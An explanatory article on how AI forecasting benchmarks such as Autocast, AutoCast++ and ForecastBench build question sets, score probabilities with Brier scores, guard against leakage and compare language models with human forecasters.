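# Autocast and open-ended forecasting benchmarks: how question sets for automated event prediction are built and what they measure

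## What a forecasting benchmark is

A forecasting benchmark is a test in which an AI system predicts real events whose outcomes it does not know, and the people running the test later score its predictions against what happened. Most tests of language models, such as GPT and Claude, have an answer key from the start, but the answers to a forecasting benchmark come from real events, sometimes months later. A typical forecasting question is whether a certain government will fall before June, and the usual answer is a probability. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, the first large benchmark to take its questions from human forecasting tournaments. The best systems now score close to the best human forecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*,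 and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, concluded from separate sets of questions.

### The parts of a question

Autocast includes the question *How many vacancies will arise on the U.S. Supreme Court in 2021?* (2021) from Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public submit forecasts. A line of background below the question text explains that the last vacancy came with the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 2020. Forecasters divided 100% probability among four options, "0", "1", "2" and "3 or more". The question opened on 29 January 2021 and closed on 1 January 2022, by which time 194 people had made 868 forecasts. The site then resolved it as "0", meaning that it declared this the true answer.

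The remaining part is the resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding the answer. Here the rule counts any new seats Congress created as vacancies. Without that provision, forecasters could reasonably have disagreed about the answer if a law had enlarged the Court. The wording would still have left it unclear whether a vacancy had "arisen" in 2021 if a justice had announced that December a retirement starting the following June, though no justice did.

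Metaculus, another large forecasting site, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because they fix what forecasters are predicting and how the site will judge their predictions. It advises question writers against "When will the United States collapse?", which it considers ambiguous, and recommends asking for the country's score in a named report in a named year. If the facts stay unclear after the event, Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous. If an assumption behind the question turns out to be false, it annuls the question. It doesn't score forecasts on either kind of question.

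A question can resolve before its deadline. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, give the example of a question on whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. It opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, but the rocket flew on 20 April and the question resolved as yes that day. A question of the form "will this happen by that date?" normally resolves early only if the answer is yes, because the event could still happen at any time until the deadline.

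### Judgmental and statistical forecasting

In statistical forecasting, people build and tune a model but don't adjust its individual forecasts. For example, economists often predict next month's unemployment rate by fitting a model to past rates. Autoregression, the textbook method, predicts each value from the values just before it. Statistical forecasting works well when there are many past observations and the future behaves much like the past.

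The Supreme Court question is poorly suited to that method. A forecaster in January 2021 could begin with a base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen. Vacancies had occurred in three of the previous ten years (2016, 2018 and 2020), so a 70% probability on "0" was a reasonable start. But Justice Stephen Breyer was 82, the president's party had just gained control of the Senate, and some Democrats wanted Breyer to leave while that lasted. No data series shows how far those facts should lower the 70%, so the forecaster has to weigh them. This is called judgmental forecasting, and most questions on the forecasting sites require it.

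Before language models, software could do little of this work because so much of the evidence is prose. A language model can read the news stories and has broad background knowledge from its training text. Halawi and colleagues add that its forecasts are quick and cheap, and that it can write out at least part of its reasoning for people to examine, whereas most human forecasts come with little or no explanation. The low cost matters because skilled human forecasters are scarce and cover only a small number of questions.

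Zou and colleagues point to a further advantage, in training. People cannot practise by estimating the chance of the Soviet Union's collapse as it looked in 1980, because they already know it happened. If a model's training text stopped in 1980, it would not include the outcome, so developers could in principle train the model on decades of old questions.

The division is not strict in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates the others from data series on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict, which are well suited to statistical models.

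### Tournaments, markets and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for a list of questions and revise them as news comes in. The organisers score the forecasts once the questions resolve. Metaculus divides its prize pools according to each entrant's accuracy and how much they forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems now compete on about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal.

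In a prediction market, people trade on the outcome of an event. Suppose a share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the share trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who believes the probability is 50% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Traders on Polymarket stake real money, while those on Manifold mostly use play money. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and combines them, so it is not a market.

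Whether people forecast or trade, the result is a crowd forecast, a single probability that changes over time. Sites calculate it differently. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. According to Halawi and colleagues, a person's *t*-th forecast on a question has weight e^√t, so a fourth forecast counts about 2.7 times as much as a first. Good Judgment Open uses the most recent 40% of forecasts, but Halawi and colleagues say it takes their mean, while Zou and colleagues say it takes their median.

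Crowd forecasts are hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined prediction of all its forecasters was consistently more accurate than that of smaller groups of its best forecasters, ranging from five to thirty people. Metaculus attributes this to individual errors largely cancelling out, as long as the whole group isn't biased in the same direction.

Some people, however, forecast much better than others, and stay better. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that the political scientist Philip Tetlock helped to lead, followed large numbers of volunteers over many questions and picked out the most accurate as "superforecasters". The term now refers to people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *Forecasting & Futurism* (2015), an actuaries' newsletter, the project then put its superforecasters into teams and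 encouraged them to collaborate, which worked very well. According to Metaculus, Tetlock's work showed that combined forecasts could outperform professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

### Live benchmarks and backtests

Anybody building a forecasting benchmark has to choose between waiting for events and using old ones.

A live benchmark collects forecasts on questions that are still open. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models tested on ForecastBench therefore cannot have learned the answers in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls live testing the gold standard, but impractical for anyone who needs results quickly, since it can take months or years. ForecastBench relies largely on short waits, but a new system still appears on its main leaderboard only 50 days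 after submission. Live tests are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. By the time a model is released next spring, the answers to this autumn's questions will be public.

A backtest, which Zou and colleagues call retrodiction, uses questions that have already resolved and limits the forecaster to information available at an earlier date. Researchers can score forecasts immediately and run every new model on the same questions, but they must hide from the model everything that happened after that date.

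Each forecast in a backtest is made as if on a particular day, called the forecast date, using nothing published later. One question can have several forecast dates, and a question about 2021 is much easier to forecast in December of that year than in February. Halawi and colleagues use up to five dates per question, with increasing gaps between them, because questions tend to be most active soon after they open. For a question open for 70 days, their formula puts the dates roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after it opens.

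Leakage is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. The most direct route is the model's training. A current model, for example, may have already learned how many vacancies arose on the Supreme Court in 2021. Researchers therefore use only questions from after the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data should contain nothing. Paleka and colleagues warn that the cutoffs developers publish are approximate and don't guarantee that later information is absent. Search is another route, because it may turn up an article from after the forecast date.

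Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had to guard against both. Their system used GPT-5.1 to search the news and make a first forecast, and a smaller model, a version of Qwen3.6 they had trained, to revise it. They tested it on ForecastBench questions from 10 May to 5 July 2026, all later than GPT-5.1's cutoff and the release of the original Qwen model. They also set the search service to return only news from before each question's publication.

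### Scoring a probability

Whichever design the builders choose, they compare forecast probabilities with outcomes, most often using the Brier score. For a yes/no question, the score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. It ranges from 0 to 1, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, and lower is better.

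| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 51% | 0.2401 | 0.2601 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If the question is treated as yes/no, the forecaster who put 70% on a year without vacancies would have scored 0.09, or 0.49 if a justice had left. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for no skill.

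The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *f*, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. If the forecaster believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 90% or 50% gives 0.25.

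A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Some plausible-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule where your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

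Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of forecasts that fell on the right side of 50%. It scores a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast the same whether or not the event happens, although the second is far more confident. If 60 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 60% every time and one who says 99% every time both have an accuracy of 60%, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.39. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes/no questions but advise against using it as the main measure.

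Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. The forecaster who said 60% every time was perfectly calibrated but gave no help in predicting which 60 events would happen. Suppose a third forecaster gives 90% to 60 of the questions, of which 54 resolve yes, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 resolve yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but also separates likely events from unlikely ones, so the Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.105.

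## How Autocast was built and what it found

Autocast combines 6,707 questions from human forecasting sites with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. Each question comes with a record of how the crowd forecast moved while the question was open. Developers train a model on the older questions and test it on the newer ones, giving it only news from before each question closed. Zou and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published the dataset in 2022 with results for four kinds of language model. The best of these got 65% of yes/no questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

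### Why they built it

Governments ordered lockdowns in 2020 partly because of forecasts of how COVID-19 would spread, and Zou and colleagues hoped automation would extend forecasting to many more subjects. They also saw forecasting as a good way to test whether a model answers hard questions truthfully, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its forecast but anybody can check it later. By contrast, people might not recognise a better answer than their own to an open problem in philosophy.

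The paper's appendix includes a questionnaire on how the research might reduce existential risk from AI. Zou and colleagues answered, roughly, that better forecasts would help political leaders avoid moments that could set off a large conflict, and that fewer conflicts would mean less pressure to turn AI into a weapon. They also hoped that forecasting tools would help society resist persuasive or manipulative AI systems. The experiments don't test any step in this long chain of reasoning. When a prize competition based on Autocast opened that autumn, *Forecasting Newsletter: September 2022* acknowledged that the competition might be connected to AI safety but didn't really see how.

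Zou and colleagues also considered the worry that better forecasting would make AI systems more capable in general. They thought the two might be separable, since IQ only weakly predicts forecasting skill among people at the extremes. They suggest in the appendix that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if the two can't be separated. The systems that have since come close to the best human forecasters are built on general-purpose language models, so progress in forecasting has been hard to separate from progress in general capability in practice.

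### Questions and news

Zou and colleagues took every question available on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, a site set up by a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They preferred tournament questions because they had found many questions in ForecastQA, an earlier set written by online workers, to be ambiguous or nonsensical.

Each Autocast entry contains the question, its background text and resolution criteria, the opening and closing dates, and the answer if there is one. It also includes the number of forecasters, the crowd forecast over time, and links that forecasters posted in the comments. It omits individual forecasts because the sites do not publish them.

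About 31% of Autocast's questions concern politics, 22% social topics, 21% science and technology, and 20% the economy. The mix shifts with the news, and social topics, which include COVID-19, rise from 12.6% of the training questions to 28.2% of the test questions. A model trained on Autocast must therefore answer questions on subjects it has seen little of, as a working forecaster must.

The news articles come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and run from 2016 to mid-2022. Because each article is dated, developers can give a model only the news published by the forecast date. They cannot use the corpus to limit what the model learned in its original training, and this later became the main problem with Autocast.

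### Splitting and balancing the questions

Zou and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets by date, because a random split, which most machine-learning researchers use, would give answers away. In their example, a training question on whether "President Biden" will pass a stimulus bill reveals the answer to a test question on whether Donald Trump will win the 2020 election. Questions that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 went into the training set, and those that closed or resolved later went into the test set. The question about Supreme Court vacancies in 2021 is therefore a test question, although it opened in January of that year.

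Of the 6,707 questions, 2,985 had not resolved when the paper came out, and some concern events decades away. These questions cannot be used for testing, but they can help in training if the crowd forecast replaces the missing answer. A developer who trains on them must discard every crowd forecast made after 11 May 2021, because those forecasts reflect later news and would give the model hints about the test period. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the unresolved questions out of their experiments.

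Autocast also balances its yes/no questions. Far more questions on forecasting sites resolve no than yes, which gives an advantage to a model that has only learned to answer "no". In the selection of Autocast test questions used in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), always answering "no" is right 71.6% of the time. The study tried four guiding texts on small language models. With each text, accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that figure, and the models answered "no" more than 93% of the time.

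To remove the advantage of always answering "no", Zou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a negated version of each yes/no question, then checked the wording by hand. For example, the answer to whether a Tesla car will demonstrate fully autonomous capability before the end of 2021 is no, so the answer to whether Tesla will fail to do so would be yes. With both versions in the set, a model that always answers "no" scores 50%.

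| Resolved questions | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Numerical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, distinct | 1,591 | 753 | 471 | 2,815 |
| Training, with negations | 3,187 | 753 | 471 | 4,411 |
| Test, distinct | 390 | 176 | 341 | 907 |
| Test, with negations | 775 | 176 | 341 | 1,292 |

Zou and colleagues report the number of yes/no questions only with negations included, which gives 775 for the test set. The test set has 907 distinct questions, of which 176 are multiple choice and 341 are numerical. The remaining 390 are yes/no questions, so the other 385 yes/no items are negations.

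This makes the results less precise than they look. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 65.4% on 775 questions. But a question and its negation are not independent. A model that handles the wording correctly will get both right or both wrong, so the second adds no information. Counting each pair once reduces *n* to about 390 and increases the margin to 4.7 points, so the model's accuracy could plausibly be between about 61% and 70%.

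The margin also depends on how consistent the model is. A model that ignored the negation and gave the same answer to both versions would get exactly one of each pair right, so it would score 50% regardless of its knowledge of the world. The yes/no items therefore partly measure whether a model can follow a negated sentence.

The counts also suggest a small flaw in the split between training and test sets. The full resolved set has exactly twice as many yes/no items as distinct yes/no questions, so every question should have a negation. But the test set is five negations short, and the training set has five too many. If the counts are right, at least five test questions had their opposite version in the training set, which is too few to change the results much.

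### The baseline systems

Zou and colleagues tested four systems, each in three sizes. The largest model had 4.3 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), which was small even for 2022. GPT-3, which wrote the negations, has 175 billion.

Zou and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a model already trained to answer many kinds of questions, on the forecasting questions without further training or access to news. It had never been trained to answer numerical questions, so they gave it the score of random guessing on those.

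T5, a general text model from Google, also had no access to news, but it was trained on the resolved questions in Autocast's training set. Its original training text came from before 2020, so it answered questions about late 2021 and 2022 using general knowledge that was about two years old and any patterns it had learned from earlier forecasting questions.

FiD Static adds news to T5, in several steps:

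1. For each day a question was open, a search program called BM25 looks for articles that share words with the question, giving more weight to rare words.
2. A second model reads the question together with each article found and puts the articles in a better order.
3. The system keeps the ten best articles from the whole period and cuts each to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words.
4. T5 processes each article separately alongside the question, then combines the ten results to produce one answer. This last step is called Fusion-in-Decoder, hence "FiD".

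FiD Temporal was meant to forecast more like a person following a story. It uses only the best article from each day. The trained FiD Static model turns each article into a list of numbers, and GPT-2, an older OpenAI text model, processes these lists in date order and makes a new forecast for each day.

FiD Temporal also differed in its training targets. The other trained systems learned only from the final answer, while FiD Temporal's target for each day was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the outcome. If the crowd gave an event a 30% probability and it later happened, the target for that day was 65%. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the crowd changes its forecast when important news arrives, and that a model trained only on final answers would not learn which news was important.

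### Results

For yes/no and multiple-choice questions the measure is accuracy. For numerical questions it is the distance between the forecast and the answer, as a percentage of the range the question allows, so lower is better. If a question allowed answers from 0 to 200, a forecast that missed by 40 would have an error of 20%. Zou and colleagues combined the three into one score:

score = (yes/no accuracy + multiple-choice accuracy − numerical error) / 2

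Perfect answers to everything give 100, and the worst possible answers give −50. The table has the largest version of each system.

| System | Parameters | Yes/no accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Numerical error (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | – | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 | 82.5 |
| FiD Static | 2.8 billion | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 | 40.6 |
| FiD Temporal | 4.3 billion | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 | 40.1 |
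| T5 | 2.8 billion | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 32.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 billion | 54.9 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 22.8 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 | 18.8 |

FiD Static's combined score is (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9)/2, or about 40.6, and the crowd's is (92.4 + 81.0 − 8.5)/2, or about 82.5. The best system therefore closed roughly a third of the gap between random guessing and the crowd.

Zou and colleagues concluded that news helps and that larger models do better. UnifiedQA improved with size even without news, from 17.2 to 22.8, though it stayed close to random guessing. Among the systems trained on Autocast questions, size seems to have helped only when the model had news. The three versions of T5, which had no news, scored 32.4, 33.7 and 32.5 from smallest to largest. Those of FiD Static, which is T5 with news, scored 33.5, 37.4 and 40.6, which suggests that larger models got more out of the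 articles.

The benefit of news varied by question type. News raised the largest model's multiple-choice accuracy by nine points, from 47 to 63 right answers out of 176. It helped little on numerical questions, where the smallest FiD Static model did worse than the smallest T5, with an error of 24.5% against 20.5%. The half-point difference between FiD Static and FiD Temporal in the combined score is too small to be meaningful on a test set of this size.

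FiD Temporal's one clear advantage was calibration. Zou and colleagues grouped the forecasts on yes/no and multiple-choice questions into bins of fifty and compared the stated probabilities in each bin with how often the answers were right. The calibration error was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd.

An error of 40% is very large. The largest FiD Static model was right on about 60% of these items overall, so it would have an error of about that size if it were nearly certain of every answer. This fits its training, which used final answers as targets. Those are always entirely right or entirely wrong, so a model would not learn from them to be unsure. FiD Temporal's targets were partly crowd forecasts, most of which are intermediate probabilities.

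Numerical questions played no part in these calibration figures. For those, the paper offers a separate practice set, IntervalQA, made of general estimation problems.

### What the gap between 65% and 92% measures

The 27-point gap is far larger than the margin of error, so the crowd certainly did better than these models. It is less clear how much better people were at forecasting, because the gap also depends on when the crowd gave its answers and how the paper scored them.

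The crowd's 92% accuracy is based on the last crowd forecast before each question closed. For the question about Supreme Court vacancies in 2021, that forecast came at the very end of December 2021, when no justice had left and anyone who followed the news could answer. When a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, the event has usually either happened by closing time or has little time left to happen. Some questions stay uncertain to the end, such as an election where the site stops taking forecasts before the count. But on many questions, the crowd's accuracy reflects knowledge of the news more than ability to predict.

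Zou and colleagues found that on questions open for at least two months, the crowd's accuracy rose steadily as the resolution date approached, and so did that of their two largest FiD Temporal models combined. The crowd's 92% is its accuracy at the end of that rise, and it would have scored lower on the day a question opened.

This timing doesn't by itself favour people over the models with news, since FiD Static could also use articles published up to the closing date. It does change what the comparison measures, because near a question's closing date the task is largely to find and understand the article with the answer. FiD Static received the opening few hundred words of ten articles, picked from the whole period mainly for their match with the question. The crowd could read anything, including official data and each other's comments. T5 had no news, so the gap between its 60% and the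 crowd's 92% mostly reflects the difference in information.

Accuracy causes a different distortion because it ignores how confident a forecast was, which probably made the model look better than it was. FiD Static was right on 65.4% of yes/no questions, clearly above chance, but if it was close to certain on every one, its Brier score would have been about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The crowd's lead could well have looked more decisive on a proper scoring rule than it does in the table.

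A simple rule might have beaten the models even on accuracy. If about 72% of the original test questions resolved no, as in the selection in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, then answering "no" to every original and "yes" to every negation would have been right about 72% of the time, more than six points better than any system in the paper. The rule assumes only that the events people ask about mostly won't happen, and uses no news or judgement about the particular case. It would have been a better baseline than random guessing, which Zou and colleagues used and which was too easy to beat.

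### AutoCast++

The best-documented attempt to improve on these results is *AutoCast++*, by Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023). They kept the design of FiD Static but changed the articles that went into it, because they believed BM25 too often picked articles on a related theme that didn't help answer the question.

Their system starts with the fifty best articles from BM25. It uses GPT-3.5, a recent OpenAI model at the time, to rate each article's relevance from 0 to 4 several times, and averages the ratings. It multiplies each average by a recency weight, which is high for articles from the parts of a question's life when the crowd's accuracy typically improved fastest, usually near the end. The system keeps the ten articles with the highest products, GPT-3.5 briefly summarizes each one, and a T5 model uses the summaries to answer the question.

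| T5 model size | System | Yes/no accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Numerical error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | FiD Static | 62.0 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| 0.2 billion | AutoCast++ | 66.7 | 43.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.8 billion | FiD Static | 64.1 | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| 0.8 billion | AutoCast++ | 67.3 | 44.0 | 19.9 |
| 2.8 billion | FiD Static | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| 2.8 billion | AutoCast++ | 67.9 | 44.1 | 19.8 |

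Yan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice result for the smallest model as a 48% improvement, which is a rise of 14.2 percentage points from a low starting point. The largest version has a combined score of 46.1 by the formula in the original paper, still much closer to FiD Static's score than to the crowd's.

They also added the changes one at a time, and nearly all the gain came from choosing and summarising the articles. With those two changes alone, the smallest model reached 65.5% on yes/no questions and 42.1% on multiple choice. They had also trained the system to track the crowd's confidence over time, but removing this training from the full version worsened results by at most 0.3 points on any type of question. The small model did slightly worse with a hundred articles than with thirty.

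Once the articles were good, a model with 0.2 billion parameters did almost as well as one fourteen times larger, which changes the earlier finding about size. The larger FiD Static models may have done better mainly because they were better at ignoring useless text. But GPT-3.5 was now doing much of the reading, so the T5 model's size no longer reflects the size of the whole system.

GPT-3.5 raises another difficulty because OpenAI gave its training cutoff as September 2021, four months into the test period. Yan and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained on data from after mid-2021 does not reproduce real forecasting conditions, and they declined to compare their system with newer language models for that reason. GPT-3.5 only rated and summarised articles, but it could still have given higher ratings to articles that agreed with outcomes in its training data, or reflected those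 outcomes in its summaries. The effect was probably small, since most of the test period came after the cutoff, but Yan and colleagues did not measure it.

The recency weight matters more for what the scores mean. Yan and colleagues' main example is a question on how many Atlantic hurricanes would reach Category 4 or above between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The most useful article their system found, from 29 November, reports that the season is almost over and names two Category 5 hurricanes, Dorian and Lorenzo. The correct answer is two. The retrieval worked well, but with one day left there was almost nothing to forecast. Including the recency weight when choosing articles added 1.1 points on yes/no questions and 2.6 on multiple choice for the smallest model, and at least some of that gain probably comes from articles like this one, published when the outcome was nearly settled.

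### How the set went out of date

Zou and colleagues called Autocast a "living dataset", promised to add questions periodically, and expected the number available to double within two years. The additions would have given developers more training data and, more importantly, new test questions. Their GitHub page for the dataset does not mention any later batch of questions.

The competition was another way to keep work on the question set going. The ML Safety Newsletter announced total prizes of $625,000, including $100,000 for a warm-up round ending on 10 February 2023. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of money for AI safety research, collapsed. A participant, hrosspet (2022), asked in *Source of funding* on the competition's forum whether the prizes depended on FTX. The organisers did not answer directly, but replied in January that they were still waiting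 for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and that the Center for AI Safety would otherwise pay for a $125,000 round. They added that the competition might move to a machine-learning conference later that year.

The Autocast competition's page lists a warm-up phase, now shown as ending on 17 April 2023, but no main round. Halawi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no machine-learning system in the competition had come close to the human forecasters.

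The last Autocast test questions resolved in mid-2022, so the training data of a model with a later cutoff may include all the outcomes. With a cutoff in, say, January 2022, the data may still include the answers to a good part of the test set. If such a model gives the right answer, nobody can tell whether it reasoned from the news of the time or recalled the outcome from training. Restricting it to the dated news corpus doesn't help, because the corpus controls only what the model reads during the test. Halawi and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for collecting new questions from 2023 and 2024.

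The gap between Autocast's questions and models' training cutoffs has since grown. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a newer forecasting benchmark, lists official cutoffs for several current models, ranging from June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the earliest is about two years after the last Autocast question resolved, so a high score from any of these models would be weak evidence of forecasting ability. A low score would also be hard to interpret, since small models may have read about an outcome without being able to recall it. For the same reason, *What Does a Harness Repair?* leaves open whether remembered outcomes helped its models.

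Autocast remains usable only with models whose training text ends before May 2021. This requirement excludes nearly every model people now want to test, but researchers can still compare ways of choosing articles for the original T5, or train a new model only on text from before that date.

The Metaculus question *When will an ML model achieve 90% of human-crowd performance on Autocast?* opened in summer 2022, when the paper came out, and is still open. Its forecasters have put the date at February 2027. A current model might reach that mark by remembering the outcomes, so unless the resolution criteria rule this out, the date will be weak evidence of when AI learned to forecast. In the comments on *Paper: Forecasting world events with neural nets*, a 2022 forum post presenting the work, a member of the team already distinguished performance on this exact set from performance on new questions,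 such as those people would ask in 2023 and 2024.

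## Where questions come from and how they are resolved

Newer models were soon trained on data from after Autocast's questions were resolved, so later benchmarks have needed a steady supply of new questions. Their builders have got these from paid online workers, forecasting sites, databases and language models. The source largely determines what the questions are about, and some methods produce questions whose wording gives away the answer.

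### Online workers

Crowdworkers, who are paid to do short tasks online, wrote ForecastQA, whose questions Zou and colleagues found ambiguous or nonsensical. According to *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024), the crowdworkers produced 10,392 questions with answers from news articles, about 50% more than Autocast has. The set has not grown since 2019.

The method is quick because the article already contains the answer, so nobody has to wait for an event or research what happened. But the workers had no forecasting experience, and a question that is clear beside its article can be meaningless without it. For example, a worker who has just read a match report might write "Who will win the game in October?" without saying which game. Anyone trying to forecast the answer would notice the problem immediately, but nobody had to forecast on these questions before they entered the set.

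### Forecasting sites and prediction markets

Halawi and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, used questions that people had written for human forecasters. They collected 48,754 from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, Polymarket, Manifold and INFER, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. After cleaning, they had 5,516 yes/no questions and kept 914 of the most recent for testing. A model could answer a few of these 914 just from knowing that they had already resolved.

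These questions take benchmark builders little work, since the sites write them and later establish the answers. Many are unusable, though. Manifold lets users ask about anything, and Paleka and colleagues found "Will I lift weights today?" among its questions. To filter out such questions, researchers usually drop those that attracted few forecasters. In the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions Manifold resolved each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that this filter also removes many reasonable questions, especially short ones that close before many people have noticed them.

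The subjects of the questions reflect what each site's users enjoy. In an early version of ForecastBench's question bank, 468 of the 914 questions from Polymarket were about sport. The largest category from Metaculus was science and technology, with 172 of 722, while 151 of the 372 from Manifold fitted no named category. A model's score on "market questions" therefore depends partly on which markets supplied them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that even together the sites cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. For example, a company is unlikely to find a market on whether its main supplier will go bankrupt.

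Many of the questions are also nearly settled by the time a benchmark uses them. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench's resolved market questions up to August 2026 and found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of them. A forecaster can get almost all of those right by agreeing with the market.

### Templates filled from databases

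ForecastBench generates the other half of its questions by program. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, chose five databases that people already maintain for other purposes and wrote a few question templates for each:

- ACLED counts battles, riots, protests and similar events around the world.
- FRED, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, holds economic series such as interest rates.
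- Yahoo! Finance has share prices.
- DBnomics supplies daily temperatures at French weather stations.
- Wikipedia supplies chess ratings, swimming records and the state of vaccine development.

A typical ACLED question, from the round of 28 September 2025, is whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. Under a second ACLED template, the answer is yes only if the count is more than ten times the sum of one and that average. A country that averages four riots per 30 days would need more than 50, so the answer will nearly always be no.

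A program can write thousands of such questions and look up the answers, so they take little work to produce. They are also repetitive, and Paleka and colleagues think a large part of ForecastBench is closer to predicting a few specific time series than to judgmental forecasting. Some templates can produce questions that need very little thought. For example, one asks whether the temperature at a French station will be higher on the resolution date than on the forecast date. If the forecast date is in late September and the resolution date is in late December, the answer is almost certainly no because of the season.

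In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) advise against asking whether a share will pass a given price. The current price already reflects what traders know, so no forecaster should be expected to beat it consistently, and most of the difference between two forecasters' scores will be due to luck.

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of the early question bank by source and topic. The totals by source are:

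| Source | Type | Questions | Share of bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Database | 3,220 | 50.3% |
| Polymarket | Market or forecasting site | 914 | 14.3% |
| Metaculus | Market or forecasting site | 722 | 11.3% |
| Yahoo! Finance | Database | 509 | 8.0% |
| Wikipedia | Database | 428 | 6.7% |
| Manifold | Market or forecasting site | 372 | 5.8% |
| FRED | Database | 166 | 2.6% |
| DBnomics | Database | 52 | 0.8% |
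| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market or forecasting site | 19 | 0.3% |
| Total | | 6,402 | 100% |

Security and defence account for 3,353 of these questions, and all but 133 of those come from ACLED. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the benchmark leans heavily towards that subject. The question bank does, but forecasters never see all of it.

### How ForecastBench draws a round

Every night a program adds new questions to the bank and removes those that have resolved. A small language model labels each question by topic and discards poor questions. Every two weeks another program draws a round, which is a set of questions for forecasters to answer. According to Karger and colleagues, it takes an equal number from each source and spreads them across that source's topics.

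Equal shares remove most of the skew. A round now has 250 questions from the five databases, so ACLED should supply about 50, or a tenth of the full round of 500. But the rule also draws heavily on small sources. DBnomics had only 52 questions in the early bank, so nearly every French weather station would appear in every round. The RAND site had only 19 questions, too few to fill its share.

ForecastBench draws its questions ten days before forecasts are due, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Teams see the questions only at the start of the due date and have until midnight to submit. Karger and colleagues wanted the ten days to survey human forecasters on some of the same questions. They kept the teams' window short and the question set large to make it impractical for people to answer by hand and submit the result as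 a machine's work.

The mix of questions in a round has changed once. Early rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them pairs of other questions. For each pair, a model had to give separate probabilities that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the autumn 2025 rounds as having 250 market questions and 250 database questions, with no pairs. Dominus found the same division in August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute still listed the same nine sources in July 2026, and announced new database questions for the autumn.

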